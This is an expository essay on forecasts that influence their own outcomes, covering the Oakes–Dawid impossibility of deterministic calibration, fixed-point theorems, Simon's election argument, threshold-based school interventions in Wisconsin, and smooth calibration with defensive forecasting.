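# How continuity and randomization let a predictor stay calibrated against its own forecasts

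## Calibration, and why no deterministic rule can guarantee it

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow. A single outcome cannot refute the forecast unless the forecast was 0% or 100%, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a long record. The usual minimum requirement is calibration, which means that when the forecaster says 30%, the event should happen about 30% of the time, and the same should hold for every other number the forecaster uses.

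Rain is a convenient example because the forecast has no effect on it, but many forecasts do affect what they predict. A published forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, and a published forecast of a traffic jam can empty the road. In the worst case, somebody who controls the event hears the forecast and wants the forecaster to look bad. Two short papers published in 1985 showed that no rule that issues one definite number each day can be calibrated no matter what happens. The proof takes only a few lines, but it depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. Much of what theorists have since learned about forecasts that affect what they predict came from relaxing one of those conditions.

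### The calibration score

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) presents the test as a graph. For each forecast value, it plots the proportion of days on which it rained among those when the forecast was close to that value. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In the studies Dawid reviewed, experienced weather forecasters were fairly well calibrated. Political and economic pundits are not well calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on optimists who gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% happened, and pessimists who gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% happened.

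To turn the picture into a single number, suppose the record covers T days. For each forecast c, let n(c) be the number of days on which the forecaster said c, and let ā(c) be the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

K = Σ (n(c)/T) · |ā(c) − c|,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. In words, K is the average gap between each forecast and the frequency that went with it, with more weight on the forecasts that came up more often. A forecaster is calibrated if K goes to zero as the record grows. Here are four forecasters over the same six days.

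| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | |
| Forecaster A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Forecaster C | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Forecaster D | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.2 |

Forecaster C said 90% on three days, and it rained on all three, a gap of 0.1. On the other three days C said 10% and it stayed dry, also a gap of 0.1, so C's average gap is 0.1. Forecaster D said 70% every day, and it rained on half of the days.

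The first two rows come from Foster and Hart (2023). They show that a perfect score may mean little, since A and B both have one even though A knew the weather and B knew only that half the days are wet. C is plainly more useful than B but scores worse.

Calibration matters mostly because it lets people use a forecast without studying the forecaster. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveler who hears a forecast of rain in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, he can apply the rule he uses at home, such as taking an umbrella above 70%. Otherwise, he first has to learn what "70%" means there. They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated. The team that ordered the stock had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money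 until the team unlearned the habit.

Some authors square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. This changes the size of the score, but on any record, one version goes to zero exactly when the other does.

### Who knows the forecast, and when

Whether a forecaster can guarantee a low score depends on whether the forecast is revealed before the outcome is chosen. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) model forecasting as a game. Each day one player chooses a forecast and the other chooses the outcome, and both know the full record of previous days. In the standard game they choose at the same time, while in the leaky game the second player sees the day's forecast before choosing the outcome. More generally, a forecast is leaked if whoever determines the outcome knows it in time to act on it.

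A deterministic forecaster follows a rule that gives one number after each possible record. For example, under Laplace's rule of succession, the forecast after n days, r of them wet, is (r + 1)/(n + 2). A Bayesian should give this forecast if they believe that every day has the same unknown chance of rain and start with a uniform prior over that chance. A randomized forecaster follows a rule that gives a probability distribution after each record, then draws the forecast from that distribution. For example, the forecast might be 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

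If the second player reacts to a given forecast in the same way every day, we can describe the reaction with a response function R, where R(p) is the probability of the event when the forecaster publishes p. For ordinary weather, R is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the chance of rain. For the bank, R may rise steeply with p. A published forecast p is correct when it equals the probability that results from publishing it, that is, when R(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of R.

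### The contrary rule

In 1982 Dawid published a theorem about coherent forecasters, meaning those whose forecasts all follow from one probability distribution over everything that might happen. Such a forecaster must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far. Dawid thought this a strange thing for rationality to require, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated. There would be no conflict if some distribution produced calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of days, but he called the existence of such a distribution "doubtful, although not impossible."

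Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no deterministic rule can guarantee calibration, and Dawid published a comment alongside the paper. According to Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, the neatest version of the argument is Dawid's. It supposes that it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 1/2. This is the contrary rule, and its response function is R(p) = 1 for p < 1/2 and R(p) = 0 for p ≥ 1/2.

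Now take any forecast c that the forecaster uses, on however many days.

- If c is at least 1/2, it stays dry on every one of those days. The frequency ā(c) is 0 and the gap is c, which is at least 1/2.
- If c is below 1/2, it rains on every one of those days. The frequency is 1 and the gap is 1 − c, which is more than 1/2.

Every gap is at least 1/2, so their average, the score K, is also at least 1/2 on every day of the record, for every forecaster. (With squared gaps, the minimum is 1/4.) The forecaster does best by always saying exactly 50%. It then never rains, and the score is exactly 1/2, far worse than Forecaster D's 0.2.

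Learning from experience does not help. Laplace's rule begins with a forecast of 1/2, and the day is dry. The next forecast is 1/3, and it rains. The next four forecasts are 1/2 (dry), 2/5 (rain), 1/2 (dry) and 3/7 (rain). After six days the score is about 0.56. It falls toward 1/2 as the record grows but stays above 1/2 from the second day on. Yet the record looks reasonable overall, since the forecasts settle near 50% and half the days are wet. The score is bad only because it treats days with a forecast of exactly 1/2 separately from days with a forecast slightly below. A test that pooled them would show little miscalibration.

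Oakes had used a gentler response. In his proof, it rains with probability f(c) after a forecast of c, where f(c) is c + 1/2 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 1 − c above that. This f has no fixed point either. On days with forecast c, the outcomes behave like tosses of a coin with bias f(c), so if the forecast recurs indefinitely, the frequency of rain tends to f(c), which never equals c. This refutes calibration, but the error can be very small. A forecaster who says 50.1% every day would see rain on 49.9% of days, and few people would object to an error of that size. The contrary rule does not allow such small errors, which is a good reason to prefer it as the standard adversary.

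Coarser bins alone do not remove the problem, even though they group forecasts such as 29.99% and 30.01%, which the score treats as unrelated. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot gets the same result with two bins, one for forecasts below 1/2 and one for the rest. The contrary rule makes every day in the low bin wet and every day in the high bin dry. At least one bin receives infinitely many forecasts, and its average forecast misses the frequency of rain by at least 1/2. The adversary needs the test to have a sharp boundary where the response switches, which the two bins provide at 1/2.

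### Why a deterministic rule leaks

A deterministic forecaster gains nothing by keeping the forecast secret until after the weather has come. Foster and Hart point out that an opponent who has the rule and the record can compute today's forecast without seeing it. For example, anybody who has counted the wet days can compute tomorrow's forecast under Laplace's rule. The opponent can therefore still play the contrary rule against a hidden forecast.

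Keeping a deterministic rule secret may well protect a forecaster in practice, but it does not guarantee calibration. For any such rule, we can work out on paper the weather that the contrary rule would produce against it. Day 1's forecast determines day 1's weather, which determines day 2's forecast, and so on, giving one definite sequence of wet and dry days. A forecaster who promises calibration "no matter what the weather" has promised it for this sequence too, and the forecasting rule fails on it even if the sequence occurs by accident.

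Mark Schervish and Dawid disagreed about how rare such failures are, or at least measured it differently. Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, even with only two bins. There are also uncountably many sequences on which every computable system fails. He concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which all computable systems fail, so the set is small in one good sense.

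Belot then moved the dispute to topology, where a set counts as negligible ("meagre") if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. He showed that the sequences on which a given forecaster succeeds form a meagre set. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a string of wet and dry days. The first player may add whatever he likes. The second then adds a run of days that go against the forecasts, long enough to push the average miss in one of the two bins past 1/4. She can do this after every move he makes, so the average miss in at least one bin does not converge to zero. A classical theorem about such games says that a set is meagre if the second player can always keep the sequence outside it.

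We can't tell from either measure how often real weather or markets resemble a contrary sequence. Dawid's measure reflects the forecaster's own confidence, and the topological one ignores probability. Still, the bad sequences are not an isolated exception that a clever rule could handle.

### The liar, the halting problem and maps without fixed points

The contrary rule has the same structure as some much older puzzles, such as the sentence "This sentence is false." If that sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true.

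The halting problem is even closer to forecasting. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If some program H could, then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "stops," and stops if H outputs "runs forever." When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong. H is a deterministic forecaster, and because H is a program, D can run it to compute the forecast and then do the opposite.

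Lawvere derived many such arguments, including those of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski, from one theorem of category theory in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted 2006). Yanofsky later restated the theorem for plain sets in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, and that version is short enough to give in full.

Let T be a collection of things and Y a collection of possible values. Let f be a table with a row and a column for each member of T, so that f(s, t) is the value in row s and column t. For the halting problem, T is the set of programs, and f(s, t) records whether program t stops when it gets the text of s. Suppose there is a map α from Y to itself with no fixed point, so that α(y) is never y. Go down the diagonal of the table and change every entry by α:

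g(s) = α(f(s, s)).

Then g is not a column of the table. If it were column t₀, the entry in row t₀ would give f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)), so α would have a fixed point, contradicting the assumption that it has none. When α means "do the opposite," g describes how D behaves, and the theorem shows that no program behaves that way. So H cannot exist, because anyone who had H could write D.

Lawvere's own statement is that if the table's columns include every function from T to Y, then every map from Y to itself has a fixed point. The familiar diagonal argument is the contrapositive.

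In the forecasting case, the table of all forecasters reduces to a single entry, and only the last step of the argument is needed. The forecaster outputs p and the outcome is α(p). These two values would have to be equal, which is impossible if α has no fixed point. The argument therefore depends on whether such a map exists. On the two values true and false, negation is a map without a fixed point.

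A traditional response to the liar paradox is to add a third value, "meaningless," for sentences that are neither true nor false. Yanofsky shows that this is not enough, using a sentence that asserts its own falsity or meaninglessness. The corresponding map sends true to false and sends both false and meaningless to true, so it still has no fixed point.

The contrary rule also defeats middle values such as 50%, because it specifies an outcome for every forecast from 0 to 1. Any set with at least two members has a map to itself with no fixed point, meaning that it leaves no member in place. But Yanofsky adds that if the set has some structure, and only maps that respect that structure count, there are fewer maps to choose from, and all of them may have a fixed point.

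The interval from 0 to 1 has such a structure, because some forecasts are close to others. Continuous maps preserve closeness, in that a small change in p makes only a small change in R(p). The obvious continuous version of negation is R(p) = 1 − p. It turns a sure yes into a sure no and vice versa, just as the liar does, but it has a fixed point at 1/2. If the predictor publishes 1/2, the event has probability 1/2. Every other continuous map from the interval to itself also has a fixed point.

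### Brouwer's theorem and Kakutani's

The proof for the interval needs only the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other must be zero somewhere in between.

Let R be a continuous map from [0,1] to itself, and let d(p) = R(p) − p. Then d(0) = R(0) is at least 0, and d(1) = R(1) − 1 is at most 0. If either is zero, that endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise d is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by continuity it is zero at some p in between, where R(p) = p.

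On a graph, the curve of R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if R is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. The contrary rule is discontinuous, and its graph stays at 1 for forecasts below 1/2, then drops to 0 at 1/2, jumping over the diagonal without touching it. The difference d jumps from values above 1/2 to −1/2, and its size is never less than 1/2. This explains the earlier lower bound of 1/2 on the calibration score, because the score cannot fall below the smallest distance between the response and the diagonal.

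Forecasters often publish several numbers at once, such as the chances of rain in two towns, and the response in each town may depend on both numbers. The forecast is then a point in a square, or in a higher-dimensional cube if there are more towns, and the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough to prove that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's theorem of 1912 covers this case when the response is continuous. Let S be a nonempty set in n-dimensional space that is compact (bounded, and containing its own boundary) and convex (containing the whole line segment between any two of its points). Then every continuous map from S to itself has a fixed point.

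A continuous map from S to itself may have no fixed point if S is not closed or not convex. The interval without its endpoint 0 is not closed, and halving every number in it leaves no point fixed. A circle without its inside is not convex, and rotating it by a few degrees moves every point. Sets of probability forecasts are both closed and convex, so in forecasting only the continuity of the response needs checking.

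In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to cases where a forecast can have more than one permitted response. Suppose each forecast p in S has a set F(p) of permitted responses, and each F(p) is a nonempty convex subset of S. Suppose also that the graph of F is closed, meaning that if a sequence of forecasts tends to p, and permitted responses to them tend to q, then q is a permitted response to p. Then some p belongs to its own set F(p).

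The contrary rule shows how a closed graph and convex values together produce a fixed point. The response is 1 just below 1/2 and 0 just above it, so for the graph to be closed, both 1 and 0 must be permitted at 1/2. Neither is a fixed point, since neither equals 1/2. But F(1/2) must also be convex, and a convex set that contains 0 and 1 contains everything between them, so F(1/2) is the whole interval [0,1]. A vertical line now fills the gap in the graph and crosses the diagonal at its midpoint, so 1/2 is a permitted response to 1/2.

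Filling the gap does not defeat the 1985 adversary, because he has already decided that it stays dry when the forecast is exactly 1/2. Kakutani's theorem becomes useful when the response at the jump is undecided and someone other than the adversary can choose it.

### What the impossibility assumes

The argument of Oakes and Dawid works only if the response has a jump, the test is sharp, and the forecast is known in advance.

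R must jump somewhere whenever the opponent settles the event for certain and his response depends on the forecast, because R then takes only the values 0 and 1. A response that varies continuously requires chance, or a crowd of people who switch at different forecasts. When R is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some forecast will be correct even though everyone has heard it.

The calibration score and Belot's two bins are both sharp, in that they can put two forecasts in separate groups however close together they are. Foster and Hart show that against this adversary, a forecaster who alternates between 49.99% and 50.01% sees rain on half the days, and so passes any test that pools the two forecasts. Vovk lists this kind of continuity, where the test treats nearby forecasts similarly, as one of two "very natural 'cheats'" that make forecasting possible again.

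The forecaster can also randomize, which removes the assumption that the forecast is known. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) introduced this approach and states that a forecaster who may not randomize loses to Nature. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the adversary in later work as adaptive and able to see everything the forecaster does except the random draw. The draw must stay hidden until the outcome is settled. Otherwise the adversary can apply the contrary rule to the number drawn, just as he did to the number computed, and the score is back above 1/2.

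## When the world responds continuously to a forecast

In a 1928 thesis, decades before the calibration results of the 1980s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the many contemporaries who hoped to chart the economy's course with new statistical methods would fail. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he held that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, which necessarily invalidated the forecast. Astronomers don't have this problem when they predict an eclipse, because the moon does not respond to their predictions.

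### Morgenstern's regress

Suppose an agency forecasts a high price for wheat at the next harvest. Farmers who believe it sow more wheat, and the price turns out low. The agency could anticipate this and announce a lower price, but then farmers sow less and the price ends up above the announcement. Farmers react to every corrected forecast too. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) traces this infinite regress, in which people's reactions falsify each adjusted forecast, to Morgenstern.

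The argument holds without an adversary, since the farmers are only trying to make money. Better data would not help, because whatever the agency learns goes into the next announcement. A good track record might make the problem worse, since farmers act more readily on a forecast they trust.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern with an analysis of prices, and Herbert Simon answered him with an analysis of elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from public ones, which can alter events. They granted that publication changes the outcome and asked whether some public prediction might come true anyway. By the fixed-point argument for the interval, there is always one that does if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and the response function R is continuous. The regress therefore shows only that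 the forecasts the agency happens to try are wrong, not that every forecast is.

This refutes little more than Morgenstern's word "necessarily". Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict perfectly in private, and publishing a correct forecast also requires knowing how people will respond to it. Morgenstern could still object that nobody knows R for a real economy, but that differs from his original claim, which was that even a perfectly informed forecaster would fail. Ignorance of that kind spoils private forecasts too.

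### Simon's proof for elections

In an election, the forecast is usually a share of the vote instead of a probability, but R works the same way. R(p) is the share a candidate receives after a pollster publishes p. Simon's proof works for both a bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward the candidate who is ahead in the forecast, and an underdog effect, in which they move toward the one who is behind. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, there is still dispute over which effect is the norm, and the answer may vary by country and type of election.

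The proof applies the intermediate value theorem to a graph of R in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side. R is a horizontal line at the candidate's level of support if voters ignore polls, and some other curve if they respond. Either way, a curve drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal, where the vote equals the forecast.

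For example, suppose R(p) = 0.70 − 0.30p. This is an underdog effect in which every ten points added to the forecast lowers the candidate's vote share by three points. She gets 52% if the pollster publishes 60%, and 55% if he publishes 50%. A correct forecast lies between 50% and 60%, and solving p = 0.70 − 0.30p gives p = 0.70/1.30, or about 53.8%.

The pollster could also find this number by working through Morgenstern's regress on paper. A forecast of 60% leads to a second forecast of 52%, which leads to 54.4%, then 53.7%, then 53.9%. Each error is three tenths the size of the one before, so the sequence approaches the fixed point without ever reaching it.

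The theorem requires only that R be continuous, whether or not the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. If R(p) = 1 − p, for example, starting from 60% gives corrected forecasts of 40%, 60%, 40% and so on forever, yet a forecast of 50% would have been right from the start. The philosopher Roger Buck took the sequence of corrections to be the point of the theorem. In a 1963 article on "reflexive predictions," meaning predictions that affect their own truth, he argued that a correct public prediction is possible provided the sequence converges. In their 1965 reply, Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake.

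Buck's own vocabulary is useful for keeping private and public forecasts apart. He called a prediction self-frustrating, as Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, summarize him, if it is true at first but becomes false when people hear it. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes true because people hear it. One response function in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) produces both kinds. It describes an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, so that extreme forecasts pull her chance of winning back toward 50%. For a candidate whose chance would otherwise be 80%, the formula becomes

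R(p) = 0.80 − 1.2(p − 0.5)².

A forecast of 80% would be correct if the pollster kept it private, but publishing it lowers her chance to about 69%, so it is self-frustrating. Publishing 73.4% makes her chance 73.4%, so that forecast is self-fulfilling, although it would have been wrong if kept private.

### Is an election continuous?

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert challenged Simon over the proof in 1982, and Simon replied the same year. Simon's critics mainly objected that he had no right to use continuous variables, since an election has a finite number of voters who each make a discrete choice. They also objected that pure mathematics cannot establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible, and that the proof was redundant because public election forecasts had already come true. Aubert complained more broadly, in the introduction to a 1984 essay reprinted in MacTutor's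 *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, that in many academic circles the best way to silence a colleague is to cite a deep theorem.

The complaint about continuity persisted at least until 1998, when Barrow wrote in *In short*, a letter to a British higher education newspaper, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices." He was answering the reviewer Steven Durlauf, who had said that this criticism of Simon "completely misses the point."

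Barrow was right about Brouwer's theorem, but a discrete version of Simon's argument gives nearly the same result. Suppose that forecasts and votes both come in whole percentages, and let d be the vote minus the forecast. At a forecast of 0%, d is zero or more, and at 100% it is zero or less. So there must be two forecasts, one point apart, where d is zero or more at the lower one and zero or less at the higher one. If moving the forecast by one point never moves the vote by more than one point, d changes by at most two points between them. At least one of the two forecasts is then within a point of the result, which is as accurate as any pollster needs.

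The other two complaints are weaker. Simon's theorem does assume that R is continuous, and only observation can settle whether a real electorate behaves that way. But Morgenstern had claimed an impossibility, which a single consistent example is enough to refute. Nor do past successful forecasts make the theorem redundant. They may have come true only because few voters paid attention to them, so they don't show that a forecast can be right when many voters respond.

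A better criticism is that economists came to treat the possibility as the normal case. John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the relevant economic model, built on the 1954 papers. Polakow and colleagues point out that those papers showed only that a forecast *might* stay accurate after people react to it, while Muth's theory assumed that it would. They add that Modigliani and Simon both viewed rational expectations negatively.

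### Schools that act on a cutoff

Small steps in the response are harmless, but a large jump may not be. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticized the theorem using social psychology. Polakow and colleagues cite him for the view that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. Institutions are the clearest examples of discontinuous reactions, because they often act when a number crosses a threshold.

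Suppose a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out exceeds 0.5. Consider pupils who drop out with probability 0.6 without help and 0.3 with it. Their response function is R(p) = 0.6 for p up to 0.5, and R(p) = 0.3 for p above 0.5. No single forecast matches the risk it produces. A forecast of 0.6 brings help, which lowers the risk to 0.3, while a forecast of 0.3 brings no help and leaves the risk at 0.6. The most accurate forecast is 0.5, which is 0.1 below the actual risk and leaves all these pupils without help.

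Kakutani's theorem restores a fixed point if the response at the cutoff can take any value between 0.3 and 0.6. The response there would have to be 0.5, so the school would have to pick by lot one in three of the pupils with a forecast of exactly 0.5 and help only those. The helped third would drop out at a rate of 0.3 and the others at 0.6, for an average of 0.5. A school with too few tutors might ration help in this way, but it would have places for exactly a third only by coincidence. A school that follows its rule strictly helps none of these pupils, and the gap remains.

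The forecaster can produce the same mixture without the school's cooperation by giving a random third of these pupils forecasts just above the cutoff and the rest forecasts just below it. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) similarly let the predictor randomize among several models. Their motivating example matches the contrary rule except in how it treats a forecast of exactly 1/2.

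Whether a jump rules out an accurate forecast depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose that being labelled a likely dropout discourages pupils, so that the risk is 0.3 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.6 above it. The jump is as large as before, but forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 are now both accurate. Only a downward jump can take the curve from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Cutoffs are therefore a problem for the forecaster mainly when the action they trigger makes the predicted outcome less likely, as help for pupils at risk is supposed to do.

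### Evidence that real responses jump

Wisconsin ran a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023. Its Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school pupil's probability of graduating on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. A pupil got the high-risk label if the estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Pupils just above and just below it should be nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would measure the label's effect.

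*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction* estimates that on-time graduation was 4.8 percentage points higher for pupils just inside the high-risk group, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6 points. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the study cannot rule out that the labels made no difference.

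Farina and Perdomo nevertheless cite this study as showing a discontinuous jump, with graduation rates *much* lower above the cutoff than below it. The data do not support that. Across all pupils, the difference is large and in the opposite direction, with nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduating on time compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. Near the cutoff, where the comparison is informative, the estimated jump is small and uncertain.

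A weak effect could have several causes. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The label itself may also have discouraged some pupils. A former Milwaukee pupil told The Markup that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). If other pupils felt the same way, their discouragement could have offset some of the benefit of extra help.

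There are also reasons to expect jumps outside Wisconsin. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of physicians who treat patients whose probability of disease exceeds a fixed threshold, and they cite empirical studies of such behaviour in medicine, education and online search. In lending, applicants usually learn only whether the bank said yes or no. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that thresholding scores in this way can break the usual continuity assumption, and that this setting has not yet been widely studied. So it is fairly clear that institutions often switch their treatment of people at a cutoff, but how far outcomes jump as a result depends on how well the treatment works.

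### Many cutoffs instead of one

Defenders of the theorem can reply that a population rarely switches all at once. Suppose there are many schools like the one above, with cutoffs spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. At a forecast p in that range, a fraction (p − 0.4)/0.2 of the schools give help, and the average dropout rate is

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.3 · (p − 0.4)/0.2 = 1.2 − 1.5p.

This function is continuous and has a fixed point at 0.48. At that forecast 40% of the schools give help, so the average is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. With only a hundred schools of equal size and evenly spaced cutoffs, R is still very nearly continuous, even though each school's response jumps. It falls in steps of 0.003, so some forecast is within about 0.0015 of the truth.

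This reply works well when only the average matters, as in forecasts of a statewide dropout rate or a national election. It is less convincing for forecasts about individual pupils. The forecast of 0.48 is right on average across the state but wrong in every school, because the rate is 0.3 in schools that help and 0.6 in the rest. Anyone who checks the forecasts school by school will notice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a related contrast between the 1954 papers, where one central forecast moves the aggregate economy, and machine learning, where predictions about individuals change what those individuals do.

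The cutoffs also have to differ, and sometimes the forecaster makes them the same. Wisconsin published risk labels along with the scores, so schools that followed the labels all switched at the same point. If a state published only the scores, each school would choose its own cutoff, which would probably make the overall response smoother. It might also make the system harder to use, since counsellors with long lists of pupils would have to choose a cutoff themselves.

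### What the theorem leaves open

When the response is continuous, a correct public forecast exists, but Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers did not address how to find one efficiently. One approach is to publish a forecast, observe the result and publish that result as the next forecast, as a company does when it repeatedly retrains a model. This can fail even in simple cases. In the example with varied cutoffs, a forecaster who starts at 0.50 observes 0.45, then 0.525, then about 0.41 and 0.58. The swings grow until the forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.6, although a forecast of 0.48 would have been correct throughout.

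There may also be more than one correct forecast. If R never rises as the forecast rises, as in the underdog example, R(p) − p keeps falling and can be zero only once. With a bandwagon response, it can be zero more than once. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published forecast of failure is at most 0.2, and with probability 0.95 if the forecast is at least 0.8, with a straight line in between. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are then all correct. An agency that publishes 95% for many such banks will be well calibrated, but its forecasts will have caused most of those banks to fail.

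Accuracy gives the agency no reason to prefer the 5% forecast to the 95% one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar case in which a model predicts a fall in the stock market, investors sell because of the prediction, and the market falls. Investors may sell even if none of them wants the market to fall, because each is better off selling before the others do.

For some forecasts, coming true is the wrong goal. Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a self-negating prophecy, since its purpose is to get a pupil the help that will prove it wrong. In the single-school example, the only forecast that can come true is 0.5. For that to happen, the school must deny help to two thirds of the pupils who receive the forecast, and half of the pupils drop out. If the forecast is 0.6, it is false, but the school helps all of them and the dropout rate falls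 to 0.3.

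## When the test is continuous: smooth calibration

Foster and Hart consider a forecaster who alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% against the contrary rule. The forecaster's ordinary calibration score is 0.5001, but they pass a test that pools the two forecasts.

Partial pooling is enough. Suppose the weight the test gives to other forecasts falls linearly from 1 for identical forecasts to zero for those ten percentage points away. The two forecasts are 0.02 points apart, so each has weight 0.998 in the other's average. Around 50.01%, the weighted frequency of rain is 49.95% and the weighted average forecast is 50.00%, a gap of 0.05 points. If the weight fell to zero within 0.02 points, the score would return to 0.5001. But however narrow the pooling, the forecaster can choose two forecasts that are close enough together, in this case by alternating between 50.001% and 49.999%.

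Alternating works only against this one adversary. If it rains every day, a forecaster who stays near 50% has a gap of 1/2 under any test. A guarantee has to hold against every adversary, including one who hasn't yet decided what to do.

### Smooth, weak and continuous calibration

Foster and Hart's standard weighting is the tent function, which gives a forecast c′ the weight

Λ(c′, c) = max(0, 1 − |c′ − c|/δ)

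when the test looks at forecast c. The weight is 1 at c and falls in a straight line to 0 at distance δ. For each day t, the test takes a weighted average of the outcomes on all days and a weighted average of the forecasts on all days, where day s has weight Λ(c_s, c_t). The smooth calibration score is the gap between these two averages, averaged over all t.

Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The sharp score is about 0.33. The smooth score is close to zero, because it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%. Foster and Hart also allow other weightings, as long as the weight never changes faster than some fixed rate L (for the tent, L = 1/δ). A forecasting procedure is smoothly calibrated to within ε if, after enough days, the score is at most ε for all such weightings and all possible outcomes.

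Sham Kakade and Dean Foster had introduced a similar notion, weak calibration, in 2004. It takes one weight function w at a time, which again may not change too fast, and requires the average of w(c_t)(y_t − c_t) to be small, where y_t is 1 if it rains on day t and 0 otherwise. Foster and Hart prove that weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent, although a weak error of ε guarantees a smooth error only of order √ε.

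In 2021 Foster and Hart proposed continuous calibration, which they consider more natural and easier to prove. It sorts forecasts into bins but can split one forecast among several. With bins centred on multiples of 10%, for example, a forecast of 47% might go 70% into the 50% bin and 30% into the 40% bin. These shares must vary continuously with the forecast. The calibration error must go to zero for every such system of bins, which implies smooth and weak calibration. A single procedure achieves this for all systems, whereas the earlier constructions had to fix L and ε in advance.

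### Defensive forecasting

The procedures that pass these tests work by correcting past errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives the simplest case, a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster adds up all past errors y − p and forecasts 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. This amounts to starting with 0 and then repeating yesterday's weather. After T days, the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain. Yet against the contrary rule, the forecasts alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and every one is completely wrong. The forecaster still passes the test because errors at 0 cancel errors at 1.

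In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, published a rule called K29, which lets errors cancel only if they occurred at similar forecasts. To choose today's forecast, compute for each candidate p

S(p) = Σ Λ(p_s, p) · (y_s − p_s),

where the sum runs over past days s. This adds up the past errors, weighted by how close each forecast was to p. A positive S(p) means that it has rained too often after forecasts near p. Perdomo and Recht give the rule in this form:

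- If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0.
- Otherwise, forecast some p with S(p) = 0.

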